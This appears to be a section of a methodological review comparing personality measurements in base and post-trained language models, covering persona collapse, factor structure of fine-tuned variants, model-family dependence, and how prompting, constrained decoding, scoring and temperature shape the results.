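In *The Chameleon's Limit* (April 2026), Xiao, Zhang and colleagues showed that a population of personas can be less varied than a human one, a problem they call persona collapse. They gave the 44-item BFI to eight tuned models, each playing 1,144 personas with 26 attributes, and compared the answers with those of 2,058 Americans. One of their measures, coverage, is the percentage of people who have at least one persona as close to them in its answers as some of their nearest human neighbours. Coverage ranged from 6% to 80%, and adding more personas hardly improved it.

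A second measure, local intrinsic dimensionality, estimates the number of directions in which answers vary around a typical respondent. It was 14.4 for people and between 4.6 and 7.3 for seven of the eight models. It does not count personality traits, because random error and peculiarities of single items also add directions. A model that answers more consistently will therefore score lower even if it distinguishes as many traits. The eighth model, MiniMax-M2-Her, scored 22.3, but it followed its personas poorly and covered only 6% of the human spheres, which suggests that much of its variety was noise.

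The exaggerated differences between personas matter more for factor analysis. Each persona had a low, neutral or high level of each Big Five trait. In Qwen3-32B, the high and low personas differed by an average of 13.7 standard deviations, whereas groups of people usually differ by less than 0.5. The assigned levels must therefore account for most of the variation in the trait scores. If a researcher assigns the five levels independently, a model that follows them this closely will produce five nearly independent factors, regardless of what it has learned about how traits correlate in people. A base model that ignores the descriptions will not, so post-training would seem to create the Big Five when it had only made the model follow the descriptions.

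Xiao and colleagues tested no base models, because base models can't reliably follow a persona instruction. They do not attribute the collapse to post-training, but they found that further fine-tuning for role-play narrowed the population in two cases. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on literary characters gave the middle rating in 83.7% of its answers, and its coverage fell from 47% to 16%. Fine-tuning on an unrelated task can instead push ratings toward the ends of the scale. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o answered the BFI as 100 personas before and after training on insecure code. The share of ratings at either end of the scale rose from 29.8% to 60.4%, whereas it was 27.1% after training on secure code.

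Post-training may also make some personas harder to play. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, October 2026) trained three models toward one side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism. The questions described everyday decisions with one option for each side. The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions when the prompt did not specify a view. With more training, they also became worse at taking the opposite side when told to, even on topics left out of the training. This was mostly because they could no longer recognise which option matched the requested view. Training them on that recognition task alone restored much of the ability.

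This is controlled evidence that one-sided training can make a model less steerable, but the training was deliberately narrow and the study did not measure the Big Five. At least one of the models, GPT-4.1 mini, was also already tuned before this training. If ordinary assistant training has a similar effect, a tuned model may be less able to play careless or hostile characters. That would restrict the range of its scores and lower their correlations. For example, suppose two normally distributed traits correlate at .50 across the personas. If the model can only portray the upper half of one trait, the correlation falls to about .33, even though the relation between the traits has not changed.

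The September 2026 study by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, compares base and tuned models directly. They changed one attribute of a persona at a time, such as its stated tolerance for risk, and measured how the model's preference between two answers changed. They did this for 57 attributes in seven pairs with 7 to 9 billion parameters. If $x$ is the effect of an attribute in the base model, the simplest prediction for the tuned model is

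$$\hat{y} = g\,x$$

where $g$ is a multiplier, or gain, that is the same for every attribute. A single gain would make all personas more or less distinct without changing any correlation between traits. The average size of the effects changed by a factor of between 0.76 and 4.96, depending on the pair, but the changes were uneven. In OLMo-3, supervised fine-tuning strengthened 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, yet the effect of gender shrank in all three tasks. Separate gains predicted answers to new questions significantly better than a single gain in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5. The improvement was modest, since the typical error in OLMo-3 fell only from 1.05 to 1.01 on the log-odds scale.

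Uneven gains can change correlations between traits. Suppose a persona's age affects both its agreeableness and its conscientiousness, and each trait also depends on one unrelated attribute of its own. If all the effects are equally large, the two traits correlate at .50. Doubling every effect leaves the correlation at .50, but doubling only the effect of age raises it to 4/(4 + 1) = .80. Zhou and colleagues used forced choices instead of inventories, so it is unknown how much the measured gains would change the correlations among the Big Five.

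In the three series of models that they followed through training, a single gain described the effect of preference optimisation much better than that of supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning may therefore do more to rearrange correlations between traits. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, found that the advice Olmo-3-7B gave without a persona also changed most during supervised fine-tuning. The share of supportive, reassuring replies rose from 26.9% in the base model to 70.2% after supervised fine-tuning, then changed much less and ended at 74.0%.

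In the base models that Zhou and colleagues tested, a trait statement had only 2% to 10% as much effect when added to a full biography as it had on its own. A sample of personas with long biographies may therefore show very little trait variation in a base model, which would make the model's answers look unreliable.

### Three factors among fine-tuned variants

Hunter and colleagues tried to increase each of 24 traits, including agreeableness, narcissism, power-seeking and cooperation, in Qwen3.5-9B, its base model, and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They used supervised fine-tuning on 50 examples and reinforcement learning in all three models, and added system prompts or examples in the prompt where suitable. The rows are therefore a mix of retrained and prompted versions of these models. Another language model rated their responses to open questions from 0 to 100, so the scores describe behaviour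 rather than questionnaire answers.

The factor analysis, published in October 2026, covered 19 of the traits and had 73 to 89 rows per model. Three factors accounted for about half of the variance:

| Factor | Traits with the strongest loadings |
|---|---|
| 1 | narcissism (.86), claiming superintelligence (.85), risk affinity (.83), power-seeking (.81) |
| 2 | agreeableness (.88), caring about the user (.83), punitiveness (−.68) |
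| 3 | honesty and humility (.92), cooperation (.78), rule-based ethics (.75) |

All three factors appeared in all three models, with congruences of at least .92, compared with a threshold of .58 for random data. Two of the models were Qwen3.5-9B and its base model, and post-training did not merge or split the factors in this one pair. This is the clearest evidence so far that post-training changes factor structure little, but it concerns how traits move under further training, so it does not show that the two models would give similar factors on a personality inventory.

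Part of the match comes from the design, because the researchers tried to raise the same traits with the same examples in every model, and the choice of traits helps determine which ones vary together. Varimax rotation also kept the factors uncorrelated. Parallel analysis supported three factors for Qwen3.5-9B and its base model but four for Nemotron. When limited to rows from supervised fine-tuning to raise a trait, it supported only one or two. Those limited analyses had 14 to 18 rows for 19 traits, which is too few to settle the number of factors.

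Fine-tuning could also create a factor by partly undoing post-training. Training Qwen3.5-9B on almost any trait moved its other traits toward their values in the base model. Across the 24 traits, the average drift correlated at .88 with the original difference between the two models. Variants that drifted further would differ from the rest on many traits at once, much like base and tuned models in a pooled sample. Hunter and colleagues subtracted the average change for each method, which removes the common drift but not the differences in drift between variants. But drift toward the base model is unlikely to explain all three factors, because variants of the base model produced them too.

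### How many independent models there are

Models from one family share pretraining data, architecture or post-training methods, so two of them provide less information than two unrelated models. Suppose each family contributes $k$ of the $n$ models, and a share $c$ of the variance of each trait lies between families. When two traits are truly uncorrelated, the uncertainty in their observed correlation is about the same as with

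$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\,c^2}$$

independent models. The table applies this formula to three samples from earlier sections, using the average number of models per group. The values of $c$ are illustrative. The last three columns give the smallest correlation that would differ significantly from zero.

| Sample | Groups | $n_{\text{eff}}$ if $c$ = .5 | $n_{\text{eff}}$ if $c$ = .9 | All independent | $c$ = .5 | $c$ = .9 |
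|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 base models | 4 families | 5 | 4 | .81 | .86 | .93 |
| 25 tuned models | 17 developers | 22 | 18 | .40 | .42 | .47 |
| 82 base models | 11 organisations | 31 | 13 | .22 | .35 | .55 |

If models within a family are very similar, 82 base models from 11 organisations can be less informative than 25 models from 17 developers. The correlation of .52 between distress and warmth in base models would then no longer be significant. This case is pessimistic because one organisation may release several quite different families.

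The true value of $c$ is unknown and probably differs between developers. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) used a scale that detects under-reporting, on which four Gemini models scored between .91 and .97, while Anthropic's Opus scored .88 and its Haiku .51. With two to four models per developer, these figures show only that models from the same developer can score similarly in one case and differently in another. Pairs can also overlap. Zhou and colleagues do not treat their seven pairs as independent replications, and two of them, Tülu and Llama 3.1, start from the same base model.

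Small samples also limit the number of factors. The average scores of six models can differ along at most five dimensions, so an analysis of them can find no more than five factors, however many traits the models have. Repeating each model 27 times does not raise this limit for differences between models. With 25 models the limit is 24. Contreras's parallel analysis indicated 19 factors. If it compared his 375 rows with 375 independent random ones, almost any stable difference between the models could have counted as a factor, which might explain the high number.

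Similarities within model families can make parallel analysis retain too many factors, even with one row per model. With 44 unrelated items and 82 independent respondents, the largest eigenvalue is about 2.8 by chance. If the respondents come from 11 equal-sized families and half of each item's variance lies between families, it exceeds 4 by chance. A researcher who uses independent random rows would set the threshold near 2.8 and might accept family differences as extra factors. The random data should therefore have the same family structure as the real sample. Leaving out one developer at a time, as Contreras did, is another useful check.

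### One set of pairs at every level

To find out how much the choice of respondents matters, researchers would have to analyse one set of base-tuned pairs in all four ways. They could take 30 pairs from as many unrelated families as possible and give every model the same inventory, with and without the same 100 short personas. Each model would answer the inventory five times per persona, each time in a single conversation so that answers within a run could be connected. For a 44-item inventory, the persona part alone would need 30 × 2 × 100 × 44 × 5 = 1.32 million answers, about five times as many as Contreras collected. For a few of the pairs, they would also fine-tune copies of both models on identical examples and give the copies the inventory.

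They would then estimate the correlations between traits separately across models, personas, runs and fine-tuned copies, once for the base models and once for the tuned ones. If the traits merge after post-training when the respondents are models but remain distinct when they are personas, post-training would have changed how models differ from each other while leaving how they represent people largely intact. If the same change appears for all four kinds of respondent, the choice of respondents cannot explain why the existing studies disagree.

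## How prompting, decoding and scoring change the comparison

Researchers have to decide how to ask each inventory question and how to turn the model's output into a rating. They rarely do this in the same way for base and tuned models, so a difference between the two sets of answers can come from these choices as well as from post-training.

### Different formats for base and tuned models

Tuned models normally receive questions in a chat template, which base models generally cannot follow. Before their main study, Plisiecki and colleagues tried three ways of questioning a base model. With a chat template, about 5% of its answers were usable. Plain completion, in which the model continues a text, gave about 50%, and constrained decoding gave 100%. They therefore used constrained decoding for all 82 base models, while almost all the tuned models answered in a chat format. As they acknowledge,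 the changes they measured between paired base and tuned models reflect both post-training and the difference in format.

Let $S$ be any result of interest, such as an intertrait correlation, and let "raw" stand for a prompt without a chat template. The usual comparison then has two parts:

$$S_{\text{tuned, chat}} - S_{\text{base, raw}} = \underbrace{S_{\text{tuned, raw}} - S_{\text{base, raw}}}_{\text{post-training}} + \underbrace{S_{\text{tuned, chat}} - S_{\text{tuned, raw}}}_{\text{format}}$$

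Suppose two traits correlate at .30 in the base model and at .60 in the tuned model's chat answers. If they correlate at .50 when the tuned model gets the raw prompt, post-training accounts for .20 of the increase and the chat format for .10. Without the raw-prompt result, we couldn't tell how much each contributed.

Studies outside personality research also often give base and tuned models different prompt formats. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) gave tuned models a direct question and base models a statement to complete. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), which asked models to rate feelings, gave its base model a prompt that broke off mid-sentence so that the model would continue it with a rating.

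Hsu and colleagues avoided the problem by giving all 14 of their models the same raw text. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) also used one format for both kinds of model, but the researchers worried that this was unfair to tuned models, which are trained to respond in a chat format, so they repeated the test on 21 tuned models with each model's own template. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models choose numbers, the researchers kept the chat template for tuned models but began the reply with "Answer:", and gave base models a text ending in "A:". Both kinds of model then had to answer immediately, but only the base models' text was a plain completion with two worked examples.

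Constrained decoding also hides missing answers, because a model that can only output a rating cannot refuse. Plisiecki and colleagues excluded 23 tuned models for giving too few valid answers, which removed 11 of their 78 base-tuned pairs. Many of the 23 were specialized for code or mathematics, or were very small models that could not keep to the answer format. A base model with the same difficulties would still have received a score. Accepting as few as six valid answers per scale restored 15 of the excluded models and hardly changed the relation between model size and distress scores, but this check does not show whether the exclusions affected the correlation between distress and warmth.

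### What forced answers can hide

Constrained decoding returns a rating even if the model was about to write something else. If $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives to option $k$, forcing a choice amounts to rescaling the probabilities of the permitted options so that they add up to 1:

$$q_k = \frac{p_k}{\mu}, \qquad \mu = \sum_j p_j$$

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, call $\mu$ the option mass. They asked tuned models to forecast how many of 100 readers would answer a multiple-choice question correctly, and the permitted answers were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The prompt quoted the question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. In one example, Qwen3-4B gave the letter A a probability of almost 1, and the option mass of the five permitted numbers was about five trillionths. The scoring method still produced a forecast, although the model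 was answering the quoted question.

Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts were no better than chance at distinguishing questions the reader got right from those it got wrong. They improved modestly when the researchers began the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about". Spacing can also matter. Adding a missing space before Mistral's reply reduced the share of answers starting with a letter from 47% to 2%. Hsu and colleagues ended their prompts with a space because the software that splits text into tokens might otherwise have merged the colon and the rating.

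Reasoning models can cause the same problem. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Qwen3-0.6B had a probability above .999 of beginning its reply with the marker that opens a reasoning block. Answer probabilities read at that point would have measured almost nothing, so the researchers closed the reasoning block in the prompt.

Rescaled probabilities can still be informative when the option mass is low. In another of Guo and colleagues' tests, the words "True" and "False" had a tiny option mass, but comparing their probabilities helped to identify correct answers. They could check this because the questions had right answers. Because personality items have no right answers, researchers need indirect checks, such as antonym pairs.

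The pilot by Plisiecki and colleagues suggests that the effect of constrained decoding matters for base models. If half of a base model's free answers are unusable, constrained decoding turns those into ratings too. These ratings may still contain information about the item, but a 100% response rate isn't evidence that they do.

### Three scores from the same probabilities

Even when the option mass is high, researchers can score an answer in several ways. They can sample one rating from the probabilities, take the most probable rating, or calculate the probability-weighted mean, $\sum_k k\,q_k$. In the invented example below, a base model and its tuned version rate the item "is talkative", once as a quiet persona and once as a sociable one.

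| | Base, quiet | Base, sociable | Tuned, quiet | Tuned, sociable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 1 | .15 | .10 | .05 | .02 |
| Probability of 2 | .25 | .20 | .70 | .08 |
| Probability of 3 | .30 | .30 | .15 | .15 |
| Probability of 4 | .20 | .25 | .08 | .70 |
| Probability of 5 | .10 | .15 | .02 | .05 |
| Most probable rating | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Probability-weighted mean | 2.85 | 3.15 | 2.32 | 3.68 |
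| Variance of a sampled rating | 1.43 | 1.43 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The base model distinguishes the personas slightly, but its most probable rating is 3 for both. The weighted mean preserves this small difference. A sampled rating has the same average as the weighted mean, but with random variation added. For personas $p$, its total variance is

$$\text{Var}(X) = \text{Var}_p\big(E[X \mid p]\big) + E_p\big[\text{Var}(X \mid p)\big]$$

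In the base model, the total variance is 0.02 + 1.43 = 1.45, and the persona explains less than 2% of it. In the tuned model, the total is 0.46 + 0.60 = 1.06, and the persona explains 44%. The table shows what would happen with a ten-item scale if every item behaved like this one and each persona were used in half the rows.

| Scoring method | Item variance, base | Item variance, tuned | Cronbach's alpha, base | Cronbach's alpha, tuned |
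|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable rating | 0.00 | 1.00 | undefined | 1.00 |
| Probability-weighted mean | 0.02 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sampled rating | 1.45 | 1.06 | .14 | .89 |

The same base model can therefore look unresponsive, perfectly reliable or close to random. A researcher using sampled ratings would conclude that post-training greatly improved reliability, while one using weighted means would find no improvement. Real models would not reach an alpha of 1.00, because they also react to the wording of each item. Weighted means also preserve small biases, such as a slight preference for one option label, so a high alpha could reflect these biases instead of the trait.

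### Temperature and repeated answers

The temperature $T$ changes the probabilities from which a model's answers are drawn:

$$q_k(T) = \frac{q_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j q_j^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the base model in the example chooses 3 for the sociable persona 30% of the time, and two repeated answers agree about 23% of the time. At 0.1, those figures rise to 85% and 74%. With greedy decoding, repeated answers always agree, although the model's original probabilities have not changed. Perfect agreement under greedy decoding therefore does not show how strongly the model favours an answer.

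Plisiecki and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 partly for this reason. When they gave 50 tuned models the same item twice, the answers correlated at only about .53 on average. In their later sample of open-weight models, the correlations for two repeated items were .25 and .49. Greedy decoding would have raised all these values to 1. Because the answers were this noisy, they also used 24 items per scale.

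Researchers cannot always control the temperature. Some reasoning models do not accept a temperature setting, and the online service used in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* did not report which temperature it had applied. The researchers requested 0.5, but three of their models may have used another value.

### Checks on one tuned model

Hsu and colleagues tested how much the prompt and scoring method affected their results. Their slope measures how strongly a model exaggerates the correlations between questionnaires found in people. They repeated the test with 50 of their 272 students and the tuned Qwen 14B model:

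| Prompt | Slope, most probable rating | Slope, probability-weighted mean |
|---|---|---|
| Standard raw text | – | 1.44 |
| Without the questionnaire's name | 1.40 | 1.50 |
| Chat template | 1.33 | 1.34 |

All five slopes are above 1, but these checks do not show whether post-training caused the exaggeration. The slope varied by up to 0.17 across the checks, not far below the average difference of 0.22 between base and tuned models. A base model's slope could also rise or fall.

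Base models may be especially sensitive to the scoring method. If their probabilities are spread over many options, small differences between students may not change the most probable rating, which would weaken the correlations. Even the tuned model shows a hint of this. With weighted means, the two alternative prompts each gave usable correlations for all 102 pairs of subscales, but with the most probable rating they gave only 98 and 94, presumably because the model gave all 50 students the same score on some subscales. Scoring the base models with weighted means could therefore raise their slopes and narrow the gap, which would fit the similar probe slopes of base and tuned models.

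### How much the prompt changes the answers

Researchers disagree about how stable tuned models' personality scores are. In 2023, *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* reported that format had little effect. The researchers gave the BFI to GPT-3.5 in 2,500 settings, combining five instructions, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five kinds of option label and two option orders. They compared the average trait scores under each choice with the averages under all the others. Only 7 of 135 comparisons differed by more than 0.15 rating points.

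Such averages can hide effects that appear only in certain combinations of settings. About 3% of the settings gave very different profiles, and nearly all of these combined numbered options, a descending scale, and Arabic or Chinese text. Average scores from direct answers also did not differ significantly from those from predicted probabilities. But the two methods may still give different factors, because scores with similar averages can have very different variances, as the worked example shows.

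Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. They gave the BFI and a 27-item test of narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness to tuned models with up to 671 billion parameters. They set the temperature to 0 for most experiments, but varied the question order 250 times and used 100 paraphrases. Larger models were more consistent, but even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had standard deviations above 0.3.

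The 2023 study and Tosato and colleagues report more similar results than their conclusions suggest. In the 2023 study, GPT-3.5's trait scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4 across settings. The researchers called this reliable because the standard deviation between people is larger, at 0.7 to 0.9. Tosato and colleagues treat a similar figure for single questions as unstable because the model should give the same answer each time. A model that answers 4 in 90% of runs and 3 in the rest, for example, has a standard deviation of 0.3. If such changes are unrelated between questions, they largely cancel out in a trait score, and the standard deviation falls to 0.1 when nine items are averaged. Changes that affect many questions together do not cancel out, and could look like a trait in a factor analysis.

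Models below 50 billion parameters became less consistent when the prompt included their earlier answers, while the four larger models tested became more consistent. Step-by-step reasoning generally made answers vary more across runs, even though most models became more certain of each rating. For example, a model may confidently reach a 2 in one run and a 4 in another. Probabilities measured after the reasoning would then greatly understate how much the answers vary.

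Tosato and colleagues tested no base models, so their results cannot show whether post-training makes answers more stable. Their rule of discarding an entire run for one invalid answer would also be hard to apply to base models. If 99% of answers are valid and errors are independent, 36% of 44-item runs would be lost. If only 50% are valid, almost no runs would remain.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), changing the option labels or their order affected answers to value questions more than other prompt changes did. Researchers who vary only the wording of the instructions may therefore miss the largest effects.

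### Adjective probabilities instead of ratings

A base model does not have to use a rating scale at all. Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, gave models 208 short stories and measured how likely they were to describe each author with each of 100 adjectives, such as "talkative" or "careless". The prompt ended with an opening quotation mark, so that an adjective was a natural continuation. If an adjective $a$ consists of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, its log-probability after story $s$ is

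$$\log P(a \mid s) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(t_j \mid s, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})$$

Common adjectives are more probable than rare ones whatever the story is about. In the base Llama 3.1 70B model, "introverted" had an average log-probability of −5.7 and "unenvious" had one of −20.0. Centring the values removes these constant differences and leaves the variation between stories. Suh and colleagues then applied singular value decomposition, which is equivalent to principal components analysis for centred data. They matched each of the first five components, which together explained 74.3% of the variance, to a Big Five trait.

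This method avoids refusals, acquiescence and preferences for option labels, and it works the same way for base and tuned models. But, as with personas that have assigned trait levels, the five dimensions were largely built into the stories, which GPT-4 wrote from profiles covering all 32 combinations of high and low levels of the five traits. The components also matched the traits imperfectly. Suh and colleagues identify the second component with openness, but its ten highest adjectives include "anxious", "introverted" and "withdrawn" and none that belong to openness.

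They also used the components to predict whether each author was high or low on each trait. The results for the tuned Llama 3.1 70B model are identical to those for Mixtral 8x22B on every trait, which suggests a copying error. In the other three base-tuned pairs, average accuracy fell after tuning in the two 8-billion-parameter pairs (from .748 to .667 and from .750 to .690) and rose slightly in the 70-billion-parameter pair (from .783 to .793). These base models therefore contained about as much usable information about the five traits as their tuned versions, or more. This is good evidence that a model can answer questionnaires poorly and still contain information about the traits. However, the test used descriptions of other people, so it does not show which factors would appear in a base model's descriptions of itself.

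### Controls for a fair comparison

A fair comparison would give every item to both the base and tuned models, with and without a chat template. Constrained decoding makes this possible even for a base model with a chat template, although the model may assign little probability to the answer options in that format. If post-training changes the factors in the same way in both formats, the format cannot explain the change. If the change appears only in the chat format, it may depend on the tuned model detecting that it is in the assistant role.

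Both models also need the same scoring method. Weighted means are a good choice because they preserve small differences in a base model's answers, but researchers should also report the most probable ratings. When a hosted model's probabilities are unavailable, researchers can average repeated samples taken at the same temperature, though this can take many samples. In the worked example, the base model would need about 63 per item before the random variance was as small as the variance between personas.

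The inventory also needs balanced keying, and each item should appear with its options in both orders, to control for the response biases described earlier.

Researchers should report missing answers for each item, model and format, along with the option mass wherever they force an answer. Refusals need particular care because they depend on the content of the question. If a tuned model refuses to answer the distress items it would otherwise disagree with, its average distress score on the remaining items will be higher. To check whether missing answers explain a difference in factors between the models, researchers can delete the corresponding answers from the base model's data and repeat the analysis.
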